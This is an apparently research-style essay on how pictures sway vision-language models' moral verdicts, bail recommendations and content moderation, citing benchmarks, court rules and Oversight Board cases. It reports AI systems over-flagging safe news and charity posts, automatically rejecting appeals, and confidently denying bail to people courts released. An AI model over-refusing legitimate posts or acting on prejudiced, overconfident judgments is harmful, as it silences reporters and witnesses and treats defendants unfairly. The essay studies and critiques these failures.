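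The trolley versions also varied the race, gender and profession of the people involved. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the numbers of people accounted for about 22% of the explained influence on its choices in caption mode and less than 5% in image mode, while the share for personal characteristics rose from 58% to 95%. Because these are shares of a total, the share for personal characteristics would rise if the numbers mattered less, even if the influence of those characteristics stayed the same. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the image made the model more biased. In another part of the study, most models' preferences between different kinds of people became weaker in image mode.

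Yang and colleagues' comparison to intuitive thinking in people is questionable because image mode changed two things at once. It added a picture of the scene and moved the text of the dilemma from the prompt into the picture. The typed prompt contained only the instruction to answer yes or no.

The researchers checked whether the models could read the text. In the part of the study about numbers of lives, LLaMA-3.2-90B's transcriptions were 99% similar to the original, so misreading can't explain its flat response. Misreading is harder to rule out for the trolley versions, where the similarity fell to 84% for LLaMA-3.2-90B and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, counting cases in which the model refused to transcribe.

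But a model can copy text from a picture accurately and still fail to use it properly. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in the dilemma study, school mathematics problems:

| How the model received the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Typed | 93.6% |
| As a picture of the text | 30.7% |
| As the model's own transcription of the picture | 94.8% |

As in the dilemma study, results were good with typed text and poor with an image, but recovered after transcription. Nothing in a picture of a mathematics problem would provoke a moral intuition.

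Sun and colleagues found that models often wrote much shorter answers when text came as a picture, and skipped the working. That can't fully explain the dilemma results, because Yang and colleagues asked for only a yes or no in every mode, so there was no written working to skip. But showing text as an image can affect models in other ways. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed passages almost perfectly but still used them differently from the same passages in typed form. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that every model tested did worse when a problem came as an image.

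Models vary a lot in how much difficulty they have reading text from images. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the mathematics problems when they were shown as pictures and 95.8% when they were typed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and several models did better with pages from real scientific papers than with the same content as plain text. Hua and colleagues found that pictures of words caused much less trouble than pictures of the things the words referred to. Difficulty reading text from an image may therefore explain much or little of the dilemma results, and the scene may have contributed too.

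An experiment with four versions of each dilemma could separate the two causes:

| | No scene | Scene added |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma typed** | Ordinary text prompt | Would isolate the effect of the scene |
| **Dilemma drawn as an image** | Would isolate the effect of drawn text | Yang and colleagues' image mode |

If a model stopped responding to the number of lives at stake when a typed dilemma came with a picture of the scene, that would support the idea that pictures distract it from the moral question. If it stopped responding to that number when the dilemma was given as an image of text on a plain background, the problem would be in how it uses text from images.

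All six models in the dilemma study are old by the standards of late 2026. Hua and colleagues tested 42 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, on exam questions in which pictures replaced some of the words. Every model became less accurate, but the average loss was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4.2 points. Ambiguous pictures could have caused part of that loss, because two people who checked a sample failed to identify the intended word about a tenth of the time. Pictures may also have less effect on newer models' judgments of moral dilemmas, but these results don't show that.

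### When a picture should change the answer

In the stress test, any change in judgment was an error because the picture was irrelevant. But pictures are relevant to many moral judgments. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,481 real pairs of images and text for *Moralise*, and in many of them the wrongdoing is mainly in the picture. A picture can also supply context that makes an action better or worse than it sounds.

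*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who feels overheated and accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky in words alone, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight, and annotators rated the action as neutral.

MM-SCALE contains 8,444 pictures, most of them paired with several possible actions, for a total of 21,977 combinations. Annotators rated how morally acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and reported whether their rating depended on the text, the picture or both. The picture mattered in 82% of the combinations, so a model that gave an action the same rating whatever the picture would often be wrong.

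Park and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When annotators had rated two actions for the same picture at least one point apart, the models put them in the right order between 53% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was also hard for people, since a single annotator agreed with the order chosen by two others about 72% of the time.

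One reason may be that the models often didn't use the picture. When a rating should have depended on it, between 54% and 79% of the explanations made no real use of it, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, though it was also the least likely to bring the picture into a judgment that should have depended on the text alone. These percentages are approximate, because a separate AI model classified the explanations and agreed with human classifications only 71.5% of the time. When Park and colleagues replaced some of the pictures with a grey patch, the ratings often stayed the same, even when the model's explanation had relied on the picture.

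MM-SCALE can therefore show that a model neglects relevant pictures, but it isn't designed to measure how much a model overreacts to them. The annotators always saw the picture, so their ratings don't show how much it influenced them. Researchers could measure that influence by asking a second group to rate the same actions from the text alone. If the picture of the overheated person raised people's average rating from 2 to 3 and a model's from 2 to 5, the model would have overreacted, at least by these annotators' standard.

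### Instability, directional bias and prejudice

A picture can affect a model's judgments in several ways that a single measure would not distinguish. A model is unstable if adding or changing a picture flips its answers without favouring either side. It has a directional bias if the flips favour one side, for example towards more guilty verdicts. Prejudice, in models as in people, is a larger shift towards an answer than the picture justifies.

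Suppose three models each judge the same 100 criminal cases. From the text alone, each returns 40 guilty verdicts. Researchers then add either a neutral or a gruesome photograph to every case, and neither photograph contains any new information:

| Model | Photograph | Changed to guilty | Changed to not guilty | Flip rate | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | 10 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
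| A | Gruesome | 10 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| B | Neutral | 15 | 5 | 20% | 50 |
| B | Gruesome | 15 | 5 | 20% | 50 |
| C | Neutral | 2 | 2 | 4% | 40 |
| C | Gruesome | 14 | 2 | 16% | 52 |

Model A is unstable. Its verdicts flip without justification when a photograph is added, which is unfair to the defendants affected, but the photographs don't make it convict more often overall. Model B convicts more often after any photograph, much as mock jurors did after seeing neutral photographs of a crime scene. Model C has the lowest flip rates, but it is the only model in which the gore itself raises the number of convictions.

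A researcher who measured only flip rates would rank C as the safest of the three. Comparing only the gruesome photographs with text would show that B and C both convict more often with the photographs, but not that a neutral photograph has the same effect on B.

Directional bias isn't always prejudice. If the photographs in this example had contained real evidence of guilt, a rise from 40 to 52 convictions might have been correct or even too small. A model can also be prejudiced without any overall directional bias, for example if photographs of injured victims raise convictions as much as photographs of weeping defendants lower them.

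The stress test mainly found instability. Moral verdicts also seem unstable. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they often flip after changes that leave the moral facts the same. Other experiments have found that images shift judgments in a particular direction. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 political news items, with and without the original image. The image increased resharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news.

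This effect resembles the way photographs make claims feel true to people. But Plebe and colleagues asked the models how a social media user they described would respond, so the models may have been predicting human behaviour. If people share news with pictures more readily, a model that predicted this correctly would seem to have the same bias. The four models they tested are also old.

In *Edu-MMBias* (2026), GPT-4o showed almost no social bias when it received written descriptions of people, but much more when it received images, especially on race, social status and health. This is closer to prejudice than the flips in the stress test, because the model's answers depended on the characteristics of the person in the picture.

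Irrelevant text can also shift answers in one direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding unrelated text to questions about images usually made models answer "yes" less often. It gives both the flip rate and the share of "yes" answers, which is good practice because neither can replace the other.

When a photograph leads a model to give more guilty verdicts, the model may have become readier to convict in general, or worse at telling strong cases from weak ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, which measures willingness to say yes separately from the ability to tell when yes is correct. If the model convicts more often in strong and weak cases alike, its threshold for convicting has probably fallen. If convictions rise in weak cases and fall in strong ones, the photograph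 has made the model less able to tell them apart. Salerno's comparison of strong and weak defence cases is the equivalent for people.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given current VLMs inflammatory and neutral pictures of the same case while keeping the facts constant. We therefore don't know whether gruesome photographs make these models more likely to convict, less likely or merely less consistent.

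The closest work covers only parts of the question. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested how AI-simulated jurors in criminal cases respond to emotional appeals in defendants' statements, but not in pictures. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict the emotions that pictures arouse in people. On one widely used set of emotional photographs, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions had an average correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings. The model can evidently extract information about how upsetting a picture is, and that information could influence a verdict. But a model might also predict a viewer's disgust accurately without becoming any more likely to convict.

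In a simple experiment, researchers could give a model the full text of the guardrail case with no picture, with a neutral picture of the car, or with the photograph of the severed leg. They would need many cases, and several neutral and gruesome pictures for each, so that the result didn't depend on an accidental feature of one image. They would also need to repeat each prompt unchanged to see how often the answer changes anyway.

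Companies block some disturbing images before their models can respond, so *Visual Affect Analysis* could test the proprietary models only on the images that got through. In a study of gruesome photographs, the blocked images would probably include many of the worst ones, and leaving them out could make a model seem less susceptible than it is. Researchers would have to report how many images of each kind were blocked and compare verdicts only on cases where both the neutral and the gruesome picture got through.

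## Vision-language models in bail and criminal judgment

Using VLMs to decide bail or guilt is still experimental. The best recent models can predict charges quite accurately from criminal case files that include recordings and images, but researchers have not tested whether the images prejudice those predictions.

### What courts use now

Courts mostly use AI for supporting tasks rather than for the decision itself. Basu and colleagues list transcription and finding relevant statutes as common uses, and mention a more recent rise in tools that help with judgments. Some lawyers have also begun to rehearse their arguments before juries simulated by language models, according to *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*.

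AI also enters criminal trials as evidence. When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the expert to show that the method is reliable. But a police officer might run a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and tell the jury the result. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces Jeffrey Bellin's point that no evidence rule directly stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

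### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. As of late 2026, it is only a draft. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, and public comment ran until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

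Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, wrote in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, but did not recommend adopting it or publishing it for another round of comments.

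The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

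Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. If a prosecutor offered a VLM's account of a surveillance video, the judge would consider whether the developers had validated the model in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators had access to it. Both considerations are sensible, but a low error rate would not show that the model interprets a video the same way with and without a bloody final frame.

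The draft's notes also suggest telling jurors that AI evidence can be wrong. That might make them more sceptical, but jury instructions have had mixed results with other kinds of evidence.

Rule 707 would not regulate judges who use AI to help them decide. It would also have little effect on bail, because Rule 1101 exempts bail hearings from most of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Preventing an irrelevant face from influencing a VLM's bail recommendation would require a different rule.

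### The bail audit

Basu and colleagues tested four open-weight VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They took the case facts from Indian bail decisions in Hindi and machine-translated them into English. They removed sentences with words such as "granted" or "rejected" because those sentences might have revealed the outcome or one side's arguments. They kept 3,316 cases for testing and paired each with all the selected Illinois mugshots of Black and White men and women.

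Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated a negative likelihood ratio:

negative likelihood ratio = share denied by the model among people the court released ÷ share denied by the model among people the court refused

At a ratio of 1, the model is equally likely to deny bail to either group, so its denials don't help predict what the court decided. A useful model would have a ratio close to 0.

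| Model | Negative likelihood ratio, unaided | Accuracy, unaided | Best accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.96–0.97 | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.86–0.89 | 48.1% | 75.7% |
| Idefics3 | 0.89–0.92 | 46.8% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.70–0.75 | 58.1% | 68.5% |

The published figures imply that the courts granted bail in about 63% of the test cases. A program that always granted bail would therefore have been more accurate than any of the four models unaided. The figures also imply that Qwen2.5-VL denied bail to about 86% of the people the courts released.

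Basu and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. In about 68% of wrongful denials, averaged across the models, the stated confidence was high. This is a good reason for judges not to rely on a model's stated confidence. But they don't give the equivalent figure for correct denials, so we can't tell whether high confidence was less common when the models were wrong.

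### Did the photograph matter?

The audit cannot show whether adding a photograph changed the decisions, or whether the faces contributed to the poor results. One of the study's research questions concerns how models behave with one or both types of input, but every condition in the results table includes a mugshot.

The audit is more informative about differences between faces because each case appeared with faces from all four groups, so differences in the cases can't explain a gap between the groups. Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant gap by race or gender, although the models denied bail to men slightly more often than to women.

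Similar averages could still hide many changes in individual cases, as similar accuracy figures did in the idiom experiment. Basu and colleagues could check for this by calculating the flip rate between faces.

Because every case was paired with every mugshot, a woman's mugshot must sometimes have accompanied facts plainly about a man, and a model might give less weight to a face that contradicts the text. In a real system, the photograph would match the file, so its influence might be larger.

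### Masking the face during training

Basu and colleagues improved the models by adding the facts of three similar past cases to the prompt and by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on bail decisions. During fine-tuning, they masked the image tokens, which sets the attention weight of those tokens to zero. They wanted the models to learn how the facts of a case lead to a decision, not to associate faces with outcomes.

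Fine-tuning alone raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 48.1% to 72.4%, and adding similar past cases and offence-type labels raised it to 75.7%. Qwen2.5-VL became slightly less accurate with fine-tuning alone, but improved greatly when it was also given the past cases.

The mask was in place only during fine-tuning. In the tests, the input again included a mugshot that the models could use. Fine-tuning had taught them neither to rely on faces nor to ignore them, so any response to faces left over from their original training could still have affected their answers.

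The next step is to mask the image during testing as well, or leave it out. If accuracy stayed the same, there would be no reason to supply a face. If it fell, researchers should ask what the model had been using, since the mugshots were of strangers and could contain no information about the cases.

Basu and colleagues supply faces because they expect future systems to receive them along with the case papers. That is a reasonable basis for an audit, but it doesn't justify building such a system. A bail decision usually depends on things like the charge, the person's record and the risk that they will flee. A photograph might occasionally be relevant, for example if it shows injuries from an arrest, but a clerk or doctor could describe those in the file. Human judges usually can't avoid seeing the accused, and faces seem to influence people's verdicts. A model can avoid any such influence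 if it never receives the photograph, and it would be foolish to give up that advantage.

### Establishing the facts one element at a time

Pictures are harder to leave out when they are evidence of the crime. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis*, with audio, images and text. The models received possible statutes and comparable past cases, but not the recorded charge or outcome.

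Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One follows the court's actual decision, another applies the statute rigidly and ignores the circumstances, and the third argues from the story without a proper legal basis. The researchers checked which of the three was closest to a model's judgment, comparing only the type of outcome and the length of the sentence.

In tests on 128 of the cases, GPT-5.6 chose the recorded charge 89.1% of the time (with a margin of error of about five percentage points), and its outcome was closest to the court's in 93.8% of cases. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B chose the recorded charge 47.7% of the time, and 30.5% of its outcomes were closest to the judgment without a proper legal basis. The recordings were public, so some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. The researchers changed people's names, but a model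 might still recognise a well-known case.

Tu and colleagues also built a system called JusticeAgent, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on charges to 78.9%. It works in four steps:

1. The system lists the elements of the offence, which are the facts that the statute requires, and records which ones depend on others. For example, there must be an injury before anyone can decide whether it was serious.
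2. A separate AI agent investigates each element. It can search the file, transcribe audio and examine images, and it must cite evidence for its finding.
3. The system marks each element as established or not established, and continues until none is left open.
4. Another agent acts as judge. It applies the law to the findings and may not rely on any fact that is missing from them.

Without the list of elements, the system's average score fell by 10.2 points, and its errors moved toward judgments without a proper legal basis.

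This method might also limit prejudice, although Tu and colleagues did not design it to do so. The agent acting as judge receives written findings instead of the original images. In Nora's case, one agent could use the photograph of her palms to find that she was conscious, while another decided who had stabbed her. The horror of the photograph would then have fewer ways to affect the decision about who stabbed her. But the agent identifying the attacker might also look at the photograph, and a finding that called the wounds "savage" could still prejudice the judge.

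JusticeAgent's average score was 24 points lower when it received only text. Tu and colleagues attribute the loss to replacing the audio with a written description, but did not test the images separately. They describe JusticeAgent as decision support, not a court.

### Why accuracy does not rule out prejudice

A model can match a court's decisions perfectly and still reproduce its prejudices. Suppose a court convicts 60 of 100 defendants after seeing gruesome photographs, but would have convicted only 50 of those 60 from descriptions containing the same information. A model that the photographs affect in the same way matches the court in all 100 cases. A model that correctly ignores their emotional effect matches it in only 90, so it looks less accurate when accuracy is measured by agreement with the court.

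Tu and colleagues' two definitions of failure don't solve this problem. If a bloody photograph led both the court and the model to give a longer sentence, the model's judgment would be closest to the court's and would count as a success.

Comparing a model's judgments with and without pictures is a better start, but the judgments also need to be checked against something other than the court's decision. In *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 83 Chinese cases with and without pictures taken from videos. With pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting charges rose from 32.5% to 33.7%, or one case. The accuracy of a courtroom simulation with several AI agents rose from 51.8% to 55.4%, or three cases. The predicted sentences also came closer to the real ones. The pictures may have supplied useful facts, or they may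 have biased the models in the same direction as the judges.

Research on text gives some reason to worry. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases, changing details that should not have affected the sentence, such as the defendant's gender or whether the trial was broadcast online. The more accurate models tended to have more biases. Many of these biases resembled those of real courts, including more lenient sentences for women.

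That is only a correlation across a few models, and it may arise partly because Hu and colleagues counted only statistically significant biases, which are easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random. Even so, we would expect this result if models learn to predict judges by learning their prejudices too.

### When an emotional appeal backfires

An emotional appeal may not sway a model the way its author intended. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* tested this with 20 language models, each playing jurors with different backgrounds and political views. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases and statements in which the defendants tried to win the jurors' sympathy, and a practising lawyer reviewed them.

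The statements made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, on a scale from acquittal to the most serious crimes. Depending on the model, about 68% to 86% of individual verdicts stayed the same. With Claude Opus 4.6, 13.7% of verdicts became harsher and 7.9% became more lenient. Gemini 3 Flash was the clearest exception to the harsher trend, with 5.3% of verdicts becoming harsher and 15.0% becoming more lenient.

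The statements also contained new information, so emotion does not explain all of the harsher verdicts. In a bribery case, a simulated juror acquitted the defendant when it was not given his statement but convicted him when it was, partly because the statement included an admission, which a juror should take into account.

When the researchers compared the statements with one another, however, those that the lawyer rated as more emotionally powerful led to more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models. So a moving statement could make a model harsher than no statement would, but less harsh than a flat one would. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers would need to give the models the same admissions and excuses in neutral language.

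## Vision-language models in content moderation

Social media companies already use AI to decide what happens to posts with disturbing pictures. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, large language models have replaced half of all human review requests, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Meta has described "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology. A model that does this work has to judge both the picture and what the author meant by posting it, and the first judgment can distort the second.

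### From a written policy to a decision

A moderation system starts from a written policy that sorts restricted material into categories, such as threats or graphic media. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. The system takes in the post's text and images, and sometimes context such as the conversation around it. It estimates how likely the post is to belong in each category and acts if the estimate passes a threshold. Meta's *Taking action* lists removing the post, showing it to fewer people and adding a warning as possible actions. The person who posted it can then appeal.

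On Bluesky, a commercial image classifier called Hive scores each picture on many features, and the platform's own code turns the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. A VLM can instead read the policy and the whole post and choose a label directly. It still applies some threshold of certainty, but that threshold isn't written in the code and depends partly on the instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to the short label definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts.

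The threshold works like a standard of proof in court. After October 7, 2023, Meta deliberately lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing posts from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them, found that this made the company less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove innocent posts. A bloody picture might lower a model's threshold without anyone intending it, just as the photograph made Sam, the juror, willing to convict on weaker proof.

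According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares new systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. One system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gives no such figure for graphic content, and a comparison with reviewers would not reveal a prejudice that the system shares with them.

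### What carries over from the courtroom

Jurors can still decide a case after a judge excludes a photograph, but a moderator who sets the picture aside may have nothing left to judge. A picture's power to upset people, which worries judges, is also often the reason for a moderation policy. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023) justifies the ban on extremely graphic videos by citing the dignity of the people shown, the danger of making violence seem normal and the risk of traumatising viewers.

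The limiting instruction is a more useful model than exclusion because it lets someone use a picture to answer one question but not another. A picture can show whether there is a wound, whether muscle is visible and whether the victim is recognisable, but it is a poor guide to whether the author praises the violence. Even so, a moderator sometimes needs the picture to answer that question too, because the caption "beautiful" may praise violence if the picture shows a corpse rather than a sunset.

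Bluesky uses software to label nudity and graphic media, and people to label rudeness, intolerance and threats. It defines its self-harm label as covering posts that promote self-harm, but the automatic rule for applying that label uses only the picture's score. A photograph of scars in a post about recovery might therefore trigger it.

### One photograph, three captions

Suppose three people post the same photograph of a man's forearm, cut deeply enough to expose the muscle. The first writes, "Soldiers did this to my neighbour at yesterday's march. Please share." The second writes, "If a cut is this deep, press a clean cloth on it and get to a hospital." The third writes, "Best thing I've seen all week. I hope it hurt."

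Under Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, a still image of exposed muscle goes behind a warning screen, and only adults can open it. Meta removes such an image if the author adds a "sadistic remark", meaning a comment that expresses pleasure in the suffering. The rules for videos are stricter:

| Caption | Photograph of the wound | Video of the wound |
|---|---|---|
| Documents abuse | Warning screen, adults only | Removed by default, though Meta may allow it after special review |
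| Gives medical advice | Warning screen, adults only | Warning screen, adults only, if Meta accepts that the context is medical |
| Celebrates the injury | Removed | Removed |

The photograph determines whether the post gets a warning screen, and the caption determines whether it stays up. If the wound in the photograph affects how a model interprets the caption, the model could easily remove the first post, because the neighbour's anger and the gore together might look like enthusiasm for violence.

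Uploading a video instead of a photograph also gets the neighbour's post removed, even though the purpose is the same. A video may be more upsetting, but it is often better evidence.

It isn't clear that a medical caption would keep the second person's video from being removed. One case in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) concerns a dermatology teacher who posted a video of someone peeling the skin from their hand, with a caption about infection and wound care. Meta removed the video, then restored it when the Board took up the appeal. Meta explained that the video showed only surface flesh and that the injury was not severe enough to justify removal, but did not cite the video's educational purpose.

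### One caption, two pictures

We can also keep the caption the same and change the picture. For example, the caption "The inquest into Tuesday's stabbing opens on Monday at 10 a.m." could appear with a picture of the courthouse or of the bloodstained pavement. The post with the pavement may deserve a graphic-media label, but a model asked whether the author takes pleasure in the stabbing should answer no for both posts.

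Suppose a model puts the probability that a post expresses pleasure at 10% with the picture of the courthouse and 25% with the picture of blood. The odds triple, from 0.111 to 0.333, so the excess shift is 3 if the picture has no bearing on the question. Both probabilities are below a threshold of 50%, so the error doesn't change how the model classifies this post. But for the more ambiguous caption "I won't pretend I'm crying about Tuesday's stabbing", the model might start at 40%, and the same excess shift would raise that to 67% and change the classification.

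The caption about the inquest already makes the author's purpose plain, so the blood adds very little evidence about it, even though people who post gore may on average be more likely to be enjoying it. A model that relied on that average would penalise reporters and witnesses for what other people do with similar pictures.

Neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, ran this test, although irrelevant pictures do change models' answers in other tasks. The best-known paired test in moderation checks for the opposite fault, ignoring a picture that changes the meaning of the words. In 2020, Douwe Kiela and colleagues published Hateful Memes, a dataset of pictures with short texts on them. For hateful examples, they added harmless versions with a different picture or different words. For example, "You'd fit right in here" would be friendly over a photograph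 of a party and insulting over one of a rubbish dump. A program that uses only the words has to give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong.

*Beyond Hate* (2026) similarly treats the harm in memes as often coming from picture and text together. A good moderator therefore has to change its answer when the picture changes the meaning and keep it when the picture only changes the mood. Success on Hateful Memes is evidence only of the first ability.

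### When platforms remove evidence

The day after a military coup in Sudan in October 2021, a Facebook user posted a video of a civilian with a severe head wound and a detached eye. In the caption, the user urged people to stand together and not trust the military. Meta's software flagged the video, and a human reviewer removed it. With the removal, Meta also limited the user's ability to post for 30 days. Three days after the post went up, Meta decided it was newsworthy enough to allow, but took nearly five more weeks to restore it because of an internal miscommunication.

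In its *Sudan graphic video* decision, the Oversight Board agreed that the video should stay up behind a warning screen. It also found that Meta had made only 17 such exceptions to its graphic-content policy in a year, and had removed 90.7 million items under the policy in nine months. Most of those items were probably not evidence of abuse, so the figures don't give an error rate. Still, it is hard to believe that only 17 deserved an exception. The Board recommended a general exception for videos that document human rights abuses, but Meta kept removal as the default.

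Words mattered more in the case described in the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022). Gunmen had killed at least 40 people in a church, and an Instagram user posted a video of the bodies without a caption. A classifier allowed it behind a warning screen. The user later added a caption that called the attack sad, followed by hashtags about gun collecting and airsoft, a game played with mock weapons.

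Soon afterwards, Meta's software removed the video because it matched an almost identical one in a bank of forbidden material. Meta later admitted that the matching video did not belong in the bank, but refused to restore the post, arguing that the hashtags could be read as glorifying the violence.

Meta also found that the user had put similar hashtags on many other posts. Someone who uses the same hashtags out of habit is about as likely to use them when mourning as when mocking, so their likelihood ratio for mockery is close to 1, however ugly they look beside the bodies. A model given only this post would lack that history. A majority of the Board wanted the video restored with a warning screen. The minority thought the hashtags appeared sadistic and could traumatise survivors, which is a reasonable concern even if the user meant no harm.

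An appeal does not always lead to human review. In a case about a video from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, Meta's software removed the post and then automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers had reported high confidence in a violation. Meta later said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, but that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. A classifier's high confidence is a poor reason to deny the author a human review if the classifier has misidentified the post's purpose.

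Similar removals continued in 2026. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) concerns two videos from a hospital and morgues after a violent crackdown on protesters. One user said the morgue footage would help people find the bodies of relatives. Meta restored both videos after the Board intervened, but the Board pointed out that much of the value of such posts comes in the first hours and days. Because the Board chooses which appeals to hear, these cases illustrate the harm a wrongful removal can do but can't be used to estimate how often wrongful removals happen.

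### How accurate current models are

Majumdar and colleagues measured how often VLMs agreed with human judgments of Bluesky posts. These are the results for 1,000 posts chosen at random, when the models had the full policy:

| System | Flagged posts that were harmful | Harmful posts it flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
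| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and falls sharply if either is low. Gemini 3.5 scored much higher than Bluesky's system, but it would also wrongly flag many more posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful. At that rate, in a million similar posts, Gemini 3.5 would correctly flag about 18,000 and wrongly flag about 15,000.

Those estimates are rough because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. The researchers, who were not professional moderators, labelled the posts themselves and saw each one without the conversation around it. They also counted a post as harmful if its text or its images broke a rule independently, so the benchmark is not a good test of posts whose meaning depends on the combination of text and images.

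Models built specifically for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, using its own list of harms, flagged 15% of 1,000 posts from organisations such as news media, governments and charities, although the annotators considered all the posts safe. The general-purpose model it was built from flagged 2% under Bluesky's policy. A system that wrongly flags so many posts from such organisations would be a bad choice for judging war reporting.

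Lu and colleagues tested context more directly. They broke platform policies into 93 small rules and assembled 2,166 cases, each an image with text, about nudity, dangerous behaviour or injuries. Some of the rules concern what a post shows. Others concern its purpose, such as an exception for posts that condemn violence. The first two columns below give F1 scores out of 100 for recognising which rules applied:

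| Model | Rules about content | Rules about purpose | Every version of a case correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 67.4 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5 | 69.7 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.9 | 61.8 | 35.4% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 83.7 | 35.9 | 13.8% |

For the last column, the researchers kept the post the same and changed its stated audience or purpose, for example from no particular purpose to a medical one. A model got credit only if it judged every version of the case correctly. Human experts did this 84.2% of the time on a subset of the cases, more than twice the rate of the best model. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety, scored higher than every other model tested on rules about content, but had one of the two lowest scores on rules about purpose.

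This test resembles the example with three captions, except that the researchers told the models the purpose. On a real platform, a model has to infer the purpose from the caption, and the author may be lying. In a related task, models had to decide whether a post contained enough information to judge. Spelling out the rules raised scores by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 did worse.

More capable models may be better at judging hate speech in context. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, researchers varied the slurs, user demographics and other features of simulated posts. The larger models' decisions closely matched those of 1,854 people, although demographic biases persisted.

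Lu and colleagues did not compare gruesome and neutral versions of the same post, so their results don't show whether gore caused any of the mistakes.

### Strict removal or context

The simplest policy is to ban graphic images whatever the author's purpose. The dating app Bumble does this in its *Violent or Graphic Content* guidelines, which forbid even graphic images of medical procedures. A model can enforce such a rule by recognising what a picture shows, which is what it does best. The rule leaves less room for prejudice, because the model never has to guess whether the author is gloating. People can't get around it by expressing insincere regret, as Meta says some users do. It also protects victims who never agreed to let strangers see their injuries.

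Leaving a video up can do serious harm too. The Oversight Board's *Errors in Meta's Enforcement Against Viral Video From Nigeria* concerns a video of two bleeding men who had apparently been beaten for allegedly being gay, in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships. The post mocked them and exposed their identities. It stayed on Facebook for five months despite repeated reports, and people viewed it more than 3.6 million times, according to Newsday. A ban on images of injuries would have covered it, but four of Meta's existing rules already did, so the case is a stronger argument for enforcing rules promptly than for making them stricter.

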